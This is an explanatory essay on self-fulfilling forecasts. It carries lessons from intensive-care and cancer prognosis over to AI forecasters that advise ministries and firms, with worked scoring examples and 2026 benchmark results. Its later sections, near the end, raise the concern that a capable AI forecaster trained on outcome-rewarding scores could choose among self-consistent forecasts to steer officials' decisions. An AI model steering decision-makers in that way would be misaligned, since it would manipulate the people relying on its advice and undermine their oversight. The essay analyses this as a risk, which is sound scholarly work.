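# How far medical prognosis can guide us about AI forecasters that advise governments and firms

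## Forecasts that change what they forecast, in hospitals and in government

Some forecasts affect the events they describe, because people hear them and act. A forecast that a bank will fail can cause the run that ruins it, and a warning of an epidemic can prompt the vaccinations that stop it. Doctors face this problem in intensive care, where a prediction that a patient will not recover often leads to a decision to stop treatment, and medical researchers have studied it closely. Governments and firms may soon face it more often, because general-purpose AI systems can now estimate the probability of almost any future event within minutes, and by some measures they do it about as well as the best human forecasters. Here, "AI forecaster" means any such system when someone asks it for the probability of a future event, not a model built for a single job such as predicting the weather. Few writers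 have examined at length how much of what medicine has learned applies to AI forecasters that advise ministries or large companies.

Mertens, King and colleagues (2021) illustrate the medical problem in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* with a fictional patient named Hans. Hans, who is 62, has a cardiac arrest. Doctors resuscitate him, but his brain has gone without oxygen and he stays in a coma. Over the next few days they run the best tests they have, and the results point to severe brain damage. They expect that if he wakes at all, he will have a lasting disorder of consciousness and a very poor quality of life. His physician and family therefore agree to withdraw life-sustaining treatment, such as ventilation, and Hans dies. The outcome matches the poor prognosis, but he would have died after the withdrawal even if the prognosis had been wrong, so his death doesn't show how accurate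 the tests were.

This situation is common, since withdrawal of treatment is the main cause of death after the first 24 hours among patients in this kind of coma. Mertens and colleagues think the decision to withdraw can be highly reasonable, and that a mistaken prognosis made on the best available evidence is tragic but not necessarily morally wrong. They think the moral failure would come later, if the people who made the decision refused to admit that it had settled a question that was still open.

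The same thing can happen in government. Suppose a ministry is considering a loan to save a failing shipyard. Officials ask an AI forecaster how likely the yard is to still be building ships in three years if it gets the loan, and the answer is 15%. The minister decides those odds don't justify spending public money and drops the plan, and the yard closes within the year. Anyone who looks back will see that a pessimistic forecast was followed by a closure, but not whether the loan would have saved the yard.

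A similar case has already come up outside government. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asked two commercial AI forecasters for the probability of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a cause that his own movement had recently put much of its money and energy into. One gave 1% and the other 2.2%. He carried on, reasoning that such an unusual question probably fell outside the range in which these systems had proved reliable. If the movement's donors had accepted the forecasts and left, the treaty would presumably have become even less likely, and the forecasts would have looked sound.

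### The vocabulary and where it came from

Mertens and colleagues define a self-fulfilling prophecy as a prediction that comes true because people act on it in a way that affects the situation it concerns. A self-fulfilling forecast gives a probability, and helps to bring about the outcome it predicts because people act on it, while a self-defeating forecast helps to prevent that outcome. If the minister had read the 15% as an alarm and doubled the loan, and the yard had survived, the forecast of failure would have been self-defeating.

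Both kinds of forecast are performative, meaning that announcing them changes the chance of the event. This can happen even if the person who asked for the forecast makes no decision. If the 15% forecast leaked, suppliers might demand cash in advance and the best welders might look for other jobs, and the yard's prospects would worsen even if the ministry went ahead with the loan. The direction of the effect is not always clear beforehand. Corrado Scognamillo, who works on crisis risk at the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), warned in The Economist's *AI models are being used to predict conflict* (2026) that predictions of unrest will tempt some regimes to crack down in advance. A crackdown might prevent the unrest or set it off.

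Mertens and colleagues also separate two kinds of self-fulfilling prediction. A prediction is transformative if it changed the outcome, as when Hans would have recovered with more time on the ventilator, or the shipyard would have survived with the loan. It is operative if it changed only how the same outcome came about, as when Hans's brain was beyond recovery anyway, or the shipyard would have spent the loan and failed two years later. Most of the moral worry concerns transformative predictions, but both kinds hinder learning because no outside observer can tell them apart. Mertens and colleagues believe their analysis holds in many fields, but they work it out only for coma after cardiac arrest and do not extend it to ministries or shipyards.

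The idea came from the study of society. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting must fail in principle, because people change their plans in response to forecasts. The sociologist Robert Merton named the self-fulfilling prophecy in a 1948 essay, which Mertens and colleagues cite. His example was a sound bank that collapses because its depositors believe a false rumour that it is insolvent. Two papers from 1954 reached a more hopeful result than Morgenstern's, one by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, the other by Herbert Simon, who was writing about election predictions. They showed that, under fairly mild conditions, a forecaster who knows how the public will react can publish a forecast that allows for the reaction and still comes true. Sometimes several different forecasts would each come true, so the forecaster can choose among them.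 Hospitals add evidence to this theory, because they record a prognosis, a decision and an outcome for one patient after another.

### Scoring a forecast

Claims about forecasting skill rely on a handful of measures, and a small example illustrates most of them. Suppose a forecaster gave four shipyards the following chances of closing, and nobody acted on the forecasts.

| Shipyard | Forecast chance of closure | What happened | Squared gap |
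|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | closed | 0.09 |
| B | 40% | closed | 0.36 |
| C | 50% | survived | 0.25 |
| D | 20% | survived | 0.04 |

Discrimination is the ability to rank cases. The usual measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case without it. Pairing each closed yard with each survivor gives four pairs. The closed yard has the higher forecast in three of them, all except B against C, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and guessing has an AUC of about 0.5.

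A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a probability of 40% happen 40% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Four cases are too few to check this, but if a well-calibrated forecaster gives 100 yards a 40% chance of closing, about 40 should close. A forecaster can be good at calibration and useless at ranking, or the reverse. If 30% of all shipyards close, someone who answers 30% every time is perfectly calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5, because they never rank one yard above another.

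The Brier score measures both qualities together. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Here the score is 0.185, the average of the last column. A forecaster who always answered 50% would score 0.25.

The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes a yard has a 30% chance of closing, and reports 30%, has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Reporting either 10% or 50% instead would raise it to 0.25. But this holds only if the forecast does not affect the outcome. If a forecaster says the yard is certain to close, and the ministry cancels the loan as a result, the yard closes and the forecaster gets a perfect score, whatever their honest estimate was.

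### How good AI forecasters are in 2026

A typical AI forecaster is a commercial language model run by a program that takes it through a long research process. Alexander tried one from the startup FutureSearch on a philanthropic project to end respiratory infections, asking whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes it gave a probability of 7%, with 212 sources, and the run cost $8. A rival system from the startup Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) gave 5 to 10%. Their agreement does not show that any of them is right, and we may not know the outcome until 2040.

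Better evidence comes from ForecastBench, an ongoing test in which AI systems give probabilities on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, claimed in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Some questions come from data series such as share prices and counts of violent incidents, and AI systems had already matched the superforecasters on those in May. The others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the Institute considers them in some ways the better test of human-like skill because they often call for judgment about novel, one-off events. In July a system from the company Cassi AI became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on these market questions.

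The Institute itself qualified the claim. Its superforecasters last made forecasts for the test in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time, and the next round of human forecasts was not due until autumn 2026. The confidence intervals overlap so much that the Institute found the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. For Cassi's system, the test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, which gives no good reason to reject equality but does not show that the two are equal.

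A month later, in *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) checked how many entrants improve on the recent market price they see alongside each market question. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than that price. None did demonstrably better after Dominus corrected for running 527 tests, because that many tests will produce a few apparent winners by chance. The two that came closest were Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices.

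Dominus accepts that this does not refute the claim of parity, since an AI system can equal the superforecasters even if neither adds much to the market price. But it does affect how useful parity is to a ministry, which may need forecasts on questions that have no market, such as whether a particular shipyard would survive a rescue. ForecastBench's operators run their own plain models, which lack the competing systems' research tools, both with and without the market price. Dominus compared the results on a 100-point index on which always answering 50% scores 50. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while repeating the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. A better-equipped system would probably score well above 51.5 without the price, but nobody has run that comparison for the outside entries.

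A separate contest addresses part of this worry. When Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, launched its FutureEval benchmark in February, its chief executive said that AI models were not yet better than its professional forecasters, and the company projected that they could be by mid-2027. In its spring tournament, a team of ten professionals then competed against a team of the strongest bots on 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy and negative scores mean the bots did worse, the bot team scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the second quarter of 2025 it had scored −20.03. The professionals still looked stronger individually, since nine of the ten beat every bot, but as a team they no longer had a clear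 lead.

The most publicised results come from the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal competition of about fifty questions. In spring 2026 humans took the top two places and Preseen's system came third. Astral Codex Ten reported during the summer Cup that forecasters on the site had given a bot a 15% chance of winning it. A bot won on 5 September. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AI systems came second and fifth, and one man in Texas had built the winner in less than 150 hours. However, the people who enter are not necessarily the best in the world, and luck matters a good deal over fifty questions. Before the summer Cup had finished, a forecaster who works with Preseen wrote in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that such results were closer to exhibitions than to stringent head-to-head competition,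 but conceded that AI forecasters could no longer be easily dismissed.

This evidence makes rough parity between AI forecasters and very good humans plausible on questions that resolve within a few months. AI forecasters are least proven on questions like the shipyard one, which are the kind a minister would most want to ask. That question looks three years ahead, whereas the Cup runs for four months. A forecaster at the British startup Mantic told the Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgment keeps an edge over such longer periods, though competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for a rigorous test. The ministry also needs a conditional forecast, with separate estimates of the yard's chances with the loan and without it. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander relayed the view of experts at the Forecasting Research Institute, who about a year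 earlier had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. They expected gradual improvement, still rated the systems below top superforecasters, and were working on a new measurement.

### Who acts on AI forecasts

There is little public evidence of governments acting on AI forecasts, and the better-documented cases involve specialised models. The Economist reported in spring 2026 that UN agencies and the Dutch foreign ministry use CAST, a model that predicts organised political violence up to six months ahead, and that the UNDP and the European Union's diplomatic service have adopted VIEWS, a conflict model from the Peace Research Institute Oslo. These models learn from records of past conflict and from indicators such as infant mortality, and they can't answer questions on unrelated subjects, such as a shipyard. Scognamillo, whose unit at the UNDP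 is among the users, considers only three public models useful, and those only where fighting has already begun. He finds all of them unreliable at predicting new conflicts.

The same report describes an agency that seems to have allowed for the effect of its own forecast. The International Organisation for Migration, another UN body, predicted on 1 April that drought, floods and fighting would drive 304,362 people in Somalia from their homes within three months. It published the forecast with reduced geographic detail. The Economist connected this choice with the danger of drawing unwelcome attention to newly vulnerable people.

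Most of the evidence on broader systems concerns trials and plans. The think-tank RAND finished its Integrated Strategic Forecasting system in February 2026. In a test requested by The Economist, the system gave a 20% chance that Iran's regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of the year. That forecast did not get the human vetting that is customary when government agencies commission one. The magazine named no agency that had acted on the system's output. A "prediction hub" at the University of the German Armed Forces in Munich is meant to serve Germany's defence ministry, and its builders are still adding to it.

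The boldest claims about how AI forecasts are used come from companies that sell them. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026), Mantic has worked for the British government and supplies a large American company with likely scenarios for regulation in its sector. A Mantic cofounder said that some customers already use its forecasts in trading decisions, and a cofounder of Preseen said hedge funds were the quickest to buy. These statements may well be true, and clients have ordinary reasons to keep quiet, but the article does not name the American company or the British department, and it describes no decision that a forecast changed.

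Betting provides clearer evidence of real reliance on AI forecasters. FutureSearch bets on Kalshi, a prediction market, wherever its system disagrees with the price, and the Hindustan Times reported a gain of 6% since June on an initial $100,000. We can learn little about ministries from this, because someone who bets on the oil price usually has no influence over it. Researchers have also begun to use these systems. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares probabilities from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch with those of human experts and the Metaculus community, but no government decision depended on these forecasts.

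Policy bodies have mostly written about what agencies should do. SCSP's *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025) recommended a joint American and British project to build AI tools for anticipating crises, and identified the agencies' data as the main obstacle. RAND's *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) argued that forecasting should complement intelligence analysts' established methods, not replace them. The most useful proposal for learning from experience is that agencies should set up a process to review how forecasts influenced decisions and what came of them. It comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, which concerns forecasts by crowds of people.

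The record may be thin partly because some governments do not keep one. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reports that, according to a freedom of information response, Britain's defence ministry has no central record of where AI has contributed to its policy papers and leaves individual staff to verify what the systems produce. Such a ministry would have trouble identifying afterwards which decisions had rested on an AI forecast, and could hardly check whether the forecast had been right.

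## The case for applying the medical lesson: accurate forecasts can guide harmful decisions

In *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, King and Mertens (2023) argue that we should be slower to call a prediction faultless if it caused the outcome it predicted. They also note that a history of accuracy naturally seems to commend a predictor, even when nobody can explain its success. If a ministry kept a full record of the AI forecasts behind its decisions, and the forecasts matched what happened, most people would conclude that consulting the forecaster had been a good idea.

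Research on medical prediction gives a more general reason for doubt. When a hospital begins to act on forecasts, it changes how it treats people, much as it would by adopting a new drug. Whether the change helps depends on which decisions change and how they affect patients, and the accuracy of the forecasts measures neither. If this reasoning is sound, it should also apply to a ministry that begins to act on an AI forecaster's advice, and a good forecasting record would not show that the advice had helped.

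### A model that harms patients and scores better for it

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. It describes a hypothetical medical centre that offers radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts have advised the centre to treat fewer patients. The centre decides to keep treating those with the longest expected survival, because the side effects seem easier to justify for them. Researchers therefore use the centre's records to build a model that predicts from a tumour's growth rate whether the patient will live for another six months.

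Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the model predicts worse survival for them and the centre stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. The centre has therefore stopped treating the patients who benefited, while still treating those who get only the side effects.

Their example has no numbers, so suppose the centre has 200 patients, 100 with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Sixty of the slow group will survive six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast group, 40 will survive that long with it and only 20 without it. At first the centre treats everyone, so its records show survival of 60% and 40%, and a model fitted to those records forecasts the same rates. The centre then restricts radiotherapy to patients with a forecast above 50%.

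| | Centre treats everyone | Centre treats only forecasts above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours (forecast 60%) | 60 of 100 survive | 60 of 100 survive |
| Fast-growing tumours (forecast 40%) | 40 of 100 survive | 20 of 100 survive |
| Overall survival | 50% | 40% |
| AUC (higher is better) | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Twenty more patients die, and both scores improve. The AUC is calculated by pairing every survivor with every patient who died. Before the change there are 100 of each, giving 10,000 pairs. In 3,600 of them the survivor had a slow tumour and the other patient a fast one, so the model ranked them correctly. In another 4,800 both patients had the same kind of tumour and so the same forecast, and by convention each tie counts as half a success. The AUC is therefore (3,600 + 2,400) / 10,000, or 0.60. After the change there are 80 survivors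 and 120 deaths, giving 9,600 pairs. The model ranks 4,800 correctly and ties on 4,000, so the AUC rises to (4,800 + 2,000) / 9,600, or 0.71.

The Brier score improves because each additional death among the fast-tumour patients lowers the penalty. Each of these patients had a forecast survival chance of 40%, so the squared error is 0.36 if the patient lives and 0.16 if the patient dies.

A model that gave every patient a 55% chance would have had an AUC of only 0.5, but it would have done less damage. The centre would have gone on treating everyone, and the 20 patients would have lived.

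The centre could have avoided these deaths and still halved the number of treatments by treating the fast group and leaving out the slow one. It could not have learned this from the model, which forecast how likely patients were to survive under treatment. The centre needed to know how much treatment improved their chances.

The story is hypothetical, but doctors do use prognosis in this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor prognosis from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. They don't claim that this score has harmed anyone.

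### When a better score goes with harm

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once people use it to make decisions, and harmful if some group of patients then has worse outcomes than before. Unlike Mertens and colleagues, they define "self-fulfilling" purely by a score, so the term covers models that change nothing and some that save lives. Models that meet both definitions are worrying because they harm patients and checking their AUC would not reveal the harm.

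The paper examines when this happens in the simplest possible setting. A hospital has two groups of patients. It used to treat either everyone or no one, and it now treats only one group. That leaves eight cases.

| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good forecast | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good forecast | No one | Benefit | Harm |
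| Patients with a poor forecast | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a poor forecast | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The pattern arises because the new policy changes treatment for only one of the two groups. The AUC rises when the gap between their outcomes widens, either because the better-off group improved or because the worse-off group declined. We can tell which happened from the hospital's old policy. At the cancer centre, for example, patients with good forecasts get the same treatment as before, so a wider gap must mean that the others are doing worse.

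The bottom row shows the opposite mistake at a second hypothetical centre, which has the same kinds of patients but has never offered radiotherapy. Its model forecasts survival of 60% for slow tumours and 20% for fast ones, and the centre decides to treat the patients with the poor forecast. Survival in the fast group doubles to 40%, and overall survival rises from 40% to 50%. But the AUC falls from 0.71 to 0.60, and the Brier score worsens from 0.20 to 0.26. A manager who watched only these scores would think the model had stopped working and might switch it off. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn against this error and say that we should sometimes hope to see worse discrimination.

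They also prove a stronger result for policies that reserve treatment for people with good forecasts. If the treatment never worsens anyone's chances, the AUC cannot fall, however well or badly the model performed on the old data. Taking a helpful treatment away from the worse-off group widens the gap in outcomes between the two groups, and so does giving it to the better-off group for the first time. A higher AUC is then guaranteed in advance, so it doesn't show whether the policy helped.

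In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, harmful self-fulfilling models appeared without extreme treatment effects and without the treatment working very differently in the two groups. The researchers invented many populations and concentrated on those where the treatment helps on average, as approved treatments generally do. According to the settings in their 2023 preprint, the strongest basic effect they allowed would raise a 38% chance of the outcome to 60%. In some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1, about as much as in the example above. The simulations used no patient data, so they can't show how many models in real hospitals behave this way.

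### Why recalibrating the model does not help

Calibration does get worse at the first cancer centre. The model was perfectly calibrated on the old records, but it still gives the fast group a 40% chance of survival when only 20% now survive. This might suggest that a hospital should monitor calibration instead of the AUC.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a theorem that limits what such monitoring can achieve. In their setting, a model that was calibrated on the old data and stays calibrated in use has changed nothing that mattered. The reasoning takes one equation. For each group,

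change in survival = change in the share treated × effect of treatment on survival.

For the fast group this is −1 × 20 percentage points, a loss of 20 points. If the forecasts were correct before and remain correct afterwards, survival cannot have changed, so one of the two factors must be zero. Either the hospital treats the group as it did before, or the treatment does not affect that group's survival.

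Any model that changes survival, for better or worse, will therefore lose its calibration. A loss of calibration shows that something has changed. If the model was known to have been exactly right before, and the mix of patients was known to be the same, the 20-point shortfall would show that survival had fallen. But a shortfall also appears when a hospital starts to receive sicker patients, and people who monitor medical AI often recommend updating the model on recent data in either case.

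If the centre does that, the new model forecasts 60% for slow tumours and 20% for fast ones. The update succeeds by every measure of accuracy: the model is perfectly calibrated, its AUC is still 0.71, and its Brier score is 0.20, the best so far. But because 20% is below the 50% threshold, the centre continues to withhold radiotherapy from the fast group, and overall survival stays at 40%.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews 84 works on predictions that influence their own outcomes and describes the same pattern more generally. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, the patient may lose a place in the queue for treatment. If the patient then dies, retraining on that death reinforces the mistake, and the model comes to overestimate the risk for similar patients. Its performance figures can also be inflated, which makes the people who rely on it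 overconfident.

### The same figures in a ministry

The same arithmetic can apply to cases other than patients. Suppose a labour ministry funds 200 local training schemes and counts a scheme as a success if most of its trainees find work within a year. Half are established schemes in prosperous cities, and 60% of these succeed with or without the ministry's grant, because colleges and employers would make up for its loss. The other half are newer schemes in poor regions, of which 40% succeed with a grant and 20% without one.

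Suppose a ministry has to cut its budget. Officials give an AI forecaster the reports on past schemes, all of which had grants, and ask how likely each scheme is to succeed. It forecasts 60% for the established schemes and 40% for the newer ones, and the ministry renews only the grants with a forecast above 50%. The number of successful schemes drops from 100 to 80. A year later, an official finds that the forecasts separated successes from failures better than they would have on the old reports, and may well conclude that the forecaster is good at identifying which schemes to fund. With the same reduced budget, the ministry could have kept all 100 successes by funding only the newer schemes, because the established ones would have done just as well without grants.

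The forecaster made no error in answering the officials' question about which schemes would succeed, but the officials then used the answer to decide which schemes to fund. *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* describes this procedure as conventional statistical advice, which is to first predict outcomes as accurately as possible and then use the predictions to allocate resources as well as possible. But the allocation itself affects the outcomes. In the paper's unemployment example, seemingly accurate predictions of high risk can become self-fulfilling.

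Accurate forecasts can do more harm when people have already been neglected. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that if a group of patients has received poor care for years, an accurate model will predict poor outcomes for them, and doctors who withhold treatment because of the forecast will prolong the neglect. The same could happen to a region whose training schemes have been short of teachers for a decade. The forecaster would be right to rate the schemes as risky, but a ministry that funded only low-risk schemes would leave them short of teachers.

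### What the argument requires

The argument depends on three conditions. The decision-maker must take the forecast into account, the decision must affect the outcome, and people must judge the forecaster by the accuracy of its forecasts. The labour ministry example meets all three, and none of them is specific to medicine.

Fybish and Susnjak describe a bank whose model rates a loan applicant as likely to default. The bank charges a higher interest rate to cover the risk, and the higher payments can cause the default. If the bank judges the model by how many of the risky borrowers defaulted, the model will look accurate. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2023) make a similar argument about criminal justice in *Making a Murderer*, where they suggest that tools such as COMPAS, which estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, may affect whether the defendant does.

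Some writers apply the point to predictive systems in general. Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025), in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, argue that when predictions steer the world towards some outcomes, developers, deployers, regulators and policy-makers take on new responsibilities. Fybish and Susnjak go further and say that predictions influence outcomes whenever they concern people. This seems too broad, because a forecast of next year's birth rate concerns millions of people but will have no effect if nobody sees it. The three conditions are a better guide, because we can use them to work out which of a ministry's questions to worry about.

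Accuracy deserves much more trust when the decision cannot affect the answer. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that assumes correct predictions cause no harm. Its main example is a system that reads chest X-rays and suggests a diagnosis such as pneumonia. The suggestion can't change whether the patient has pneumonia, and a doctor with the right diagnosis will usually do at least as well as one with the wrong diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues accept that this can fail, for instance if doctors act contrary to what the system suggests. They restrict the method to cases where the prediction does not influence the true answer, which excludes the cancer centre.

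Ministries ask many questions of this safer kind, about outcomes they have little or no power to change. An agriculture ministry can't change next month's rainfall, and a small country's foreign ministry usually has little influence over an election on another continent. A more accurate forecaster is generally a better adviser on such questions. The medical lesson applies when officials ask about outcomes that depend on what they are about to decide, such as whether a training scheme will succeed or a shipyard will survive.

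How the ministry judges success also matters. If the labour ministry had counted successful schemes instead of checking forecasts, it would have noticed the drop from 100 to 80. It might have blamed a weak economy, but it would at least have been tracking the right number. Hospitals record deaths whether or not anyone is evaluating a model, yet the American and European medicines regulators have planned to monitor medical AI mainly by its predictive performance.

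### How far the proofs reach

Van Amsterdam and colleagues acknowledge that their setting is simple. They assume that the hospital used to treat everyone or no one, that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, and that the hospital now uses a fixed threshold to decide who gets treatment. They leave more complicated cases to future work. None of these assumptions holds for a ministry, so we need to ask which parts of the argument still apply.

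Few governments have ever funded every shipyard or none. If officials were already choosing case by case, the table of eight cases doesn't apply, because nobody can tell from the old policy which group's treatment has changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues discourage relying on the table for new models anyway. They offer it as a way to work out afterwards whether a hospital did harm by using a model it hadn't properly tested, and they consider a cluster randomized trial the best test of a new one. Without the table, there is one less way to detect harm, but a high AUC is no more reassuring than before.

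The second assumption matters more for the theorem about calibration. When a model separates cases into only two groups, each forecast applies to one group, so any change in that group's outcomes must make the forecast miscalibrated. An AI forecaster draws on hundreds of sources and may give the same probability to very different cases. Suppose it gives 100 schemes a 40% chance of success with a grant, and all of them lose their grants. Half depended on the money, and their success rate falls to 20%. The other half had to follow a rigid curriculum as a condition of the grant, and their success rate rises to 60% once they are free of it. In total, 40 of the 100 schemes still succeed, so the forecasts remain calibrated even though losing the grant greatly changed every scheme's chances. The theorem fails here, which makes good calibration even weaker evidence that nobody was harmed.

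*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) gives a medical example in which calibration hides harm even though the model doesn't affect the outcomes it predicts. The model assigns an 80% risk to 50 people and a 20% risk to another 50, and doctors treat anyone above 50%. The forecasts are right on average for each group. But the high-risk group includes 10 men whose true risk is 40%, and the low-risk group includes 10 women whose true risk is 60%, so doctors treat the 10 men unnecessarily and leave the 10 women without treatment they need.

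According to the same paper, decisions based on a model that is calibrated in this sense are on average no worse than treating everyone or treating no one. This may seem to contradict van Amsterdam and colleagues, because the cancer centre's model was calibrated on its records, yet using it was worse than treating everyone. The results are compatible because the guarantee assumes that the risks are fixed and that treatment is worthwhile for anyone above the threshold, whereas at the cancer centre the patients above the threshold were the ones who gained nothing from treatment. A ministry can rely on the guarantee only if it knows that its money does the most good where the forecast is highest, or where it is lowest, and it cannot learn this from the forecast alone.

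The third assumption, the fixed threshold, is the least realistic for governments. Ministers weigh forecasts against other considerations and often overrule them. This discretion reduces the harm, but accuracy scores can still improve while outcomes get worse. Suppose officials apply the 50% rule to only half of the newer training schemes, picked more or less at random, and fund the rest anyway. Then 30 of the 100 newer schemes succeed, and 90 succeed in total. The damage is halved, but the scores still improve, to an AUC of 0.65 and a Brier score of 0.23. Discretion helps much more if officials use it well. An official who knew that the newer schemes depended on their grants could have avoided the whole loss, just as an experienced oncologist would have objected to the centre's policy. We can't work out from van Amsterdam and colleagues' mathematics how often officials have such knowledge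 and act on it against a confident forecast.

Officials also ask open questions, which may be the largest difference from the hospital. A minister might ask what will happen to a port town if the shipyard closes, or which of the department's plans is most likely to go wrong. There is no series of 200 similar cases from which to calculate an AUC, so the theorems do not apply. The basic reasoning still holds, because accuracy does not show that acting on a forecast helped, whether there is one forecast or a hundred. But the minister can also ask how the yard would do with the loan and without it, and compare the answers, which the cancer centre's model did not allow. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend that medical researchers build models that answer this kind of question by estimating outcomes under each treatment or the difference that treatment makes. They add that such models need either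 large randomized trials or records in which nothing unmeasured influenced both the treatment and the outcome. A ministry can put the question to a general-purpose system in a minute, but asking gives it no more evidence about whether the answer is right.

Despite these limits, the proofs show that accuracy alone cannot establish that a forecaster's advice is beneficial. They do not show that accurate forecasters usually do harm, which would be surprising because people often make better decisions when they know more. How often harm occurs depends on whether ministries tend to spend money where prospects are good or where the money makes a difference, and no one has measured that for AI forecasters.

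### What a forecasting benchmark can show

Almost everything we know about the skill of AI forecasters comes from contests such as ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments, where nobody with power over the outcome is likely to act on the entries. A bot's forecast of Tesla's production, for example, does not lead Tesla to build more cars. This is a strength of the contests, because all the entrants face the same events, none can improve a score by changing what happens, and the Brier score rewards honest forecasts.

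It also limits what contest results mean for a ministry. A contest is like testing the cancer centre's model on old records before anyone used it. The model would have passed, since its forecasts of 60% and 40% were exactly right for patients who all received radiotherapy. But the test could not have shown what the centre would do with the forecasts, or that the patients with poor forecasts were the ones who needed the treatment. Similarly, matching superforecasters on questions about share prices and foreign elections is good evidence that a system can estimate the chances of events it doesn't influence. We can learn little from it about which grants a ministry will cancel after reading a forecast, and nothing about what those grants were achieving.

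Testing rival forecasters on a ministry's own past decisions can mislead it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that, with enough cases to learn from, one can always find forecasts that are calibrated even though they influence what they predict. But these forecasts can be perfectly calibrated and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. No rival looks better on the resulting record, because the record contains only outcomes that the first forecaster helped to produce. Perdomo prefers to judge each forecaster on the outcomes that would have followed from its own use.

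The cancer centre example shows how much difference this makes and where it stops helping. After the update, the model that forecasts 60% and 20% has a Brier score of 0.20 on the centre's recent records, while the useless model that gives everyone 55% would score 0.26. Perdomo's comparison is fairer because it scores the useless model on the outcomes that would have followed from using it. The centre would have treated everyone, and the useless model would have scored 0.25. That is still worse than 0.20, although 20 more patients would be alive, because survival in the fast group is easier to forecast when four patients in five die, as they do when the centre uses the first model.

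To find out whether its forecaster is helping, a ministry therefore has to measure outcomes, such as how many schemes succeed or how many yards stay open, and estimate what they would have been without the forecasts. Perdomo notes that a scoring rule can reward a forecaster for bringing about a desired outcome as well as for predicting it correctly. Training on such a score would give the forecaster an incentive to influence the ministry, a problem the cancer centre's simple model did not pose.

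## The case that a capable AI forecaster is a different problem: it can choose among forecasts

The cancer centre's model took a tumour's growth rate, applied a formula and returned 60% or 40%. It would have returned the same number however the centre planned to use it, so all the harm came from the way people used an accurate forecast. Someone sceptical of the medical comparison could accept this and still object that a capable AI forecaster works differently. It may have enough information about ministers, banks and suppliers to estimate how they would react to each answer it could give. If more than one answer would prove correct once people reacted to it, the system's internal workings determine which one it gives.

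Suppose the minister asks only whether the shipyard will still be building ships in three years, and will lend if the forecast is above 50%. The yard has a 60% chance with the loan and a 5% chance without it. If the forecaster answers 60%, the minister lends and the forecast is right. If it answers 5%, the minister doesn't lend and the forecast is also right. Neither forecast is more accurate than the other, but the forecaster's choice between them decides whether the yard gets the loan. A risk score would be based on how often similar yards had survived. It might be misleading, but the formula could not have chosen it for its effect on the minister's decision.

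### Several forecasts can each come true

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, uses a reaction function f to describe the problem, where f(p) is the true probability of an event after the forecast p is announced. The function is flat for next month's rainfall, because the forecast doesn't affect the weather. For the shipyard, it jumps from 5% to 60% as the forecast passes 50%. A forecast is self-consistent if it is still correct after people have heard it, so that f(p) = p.

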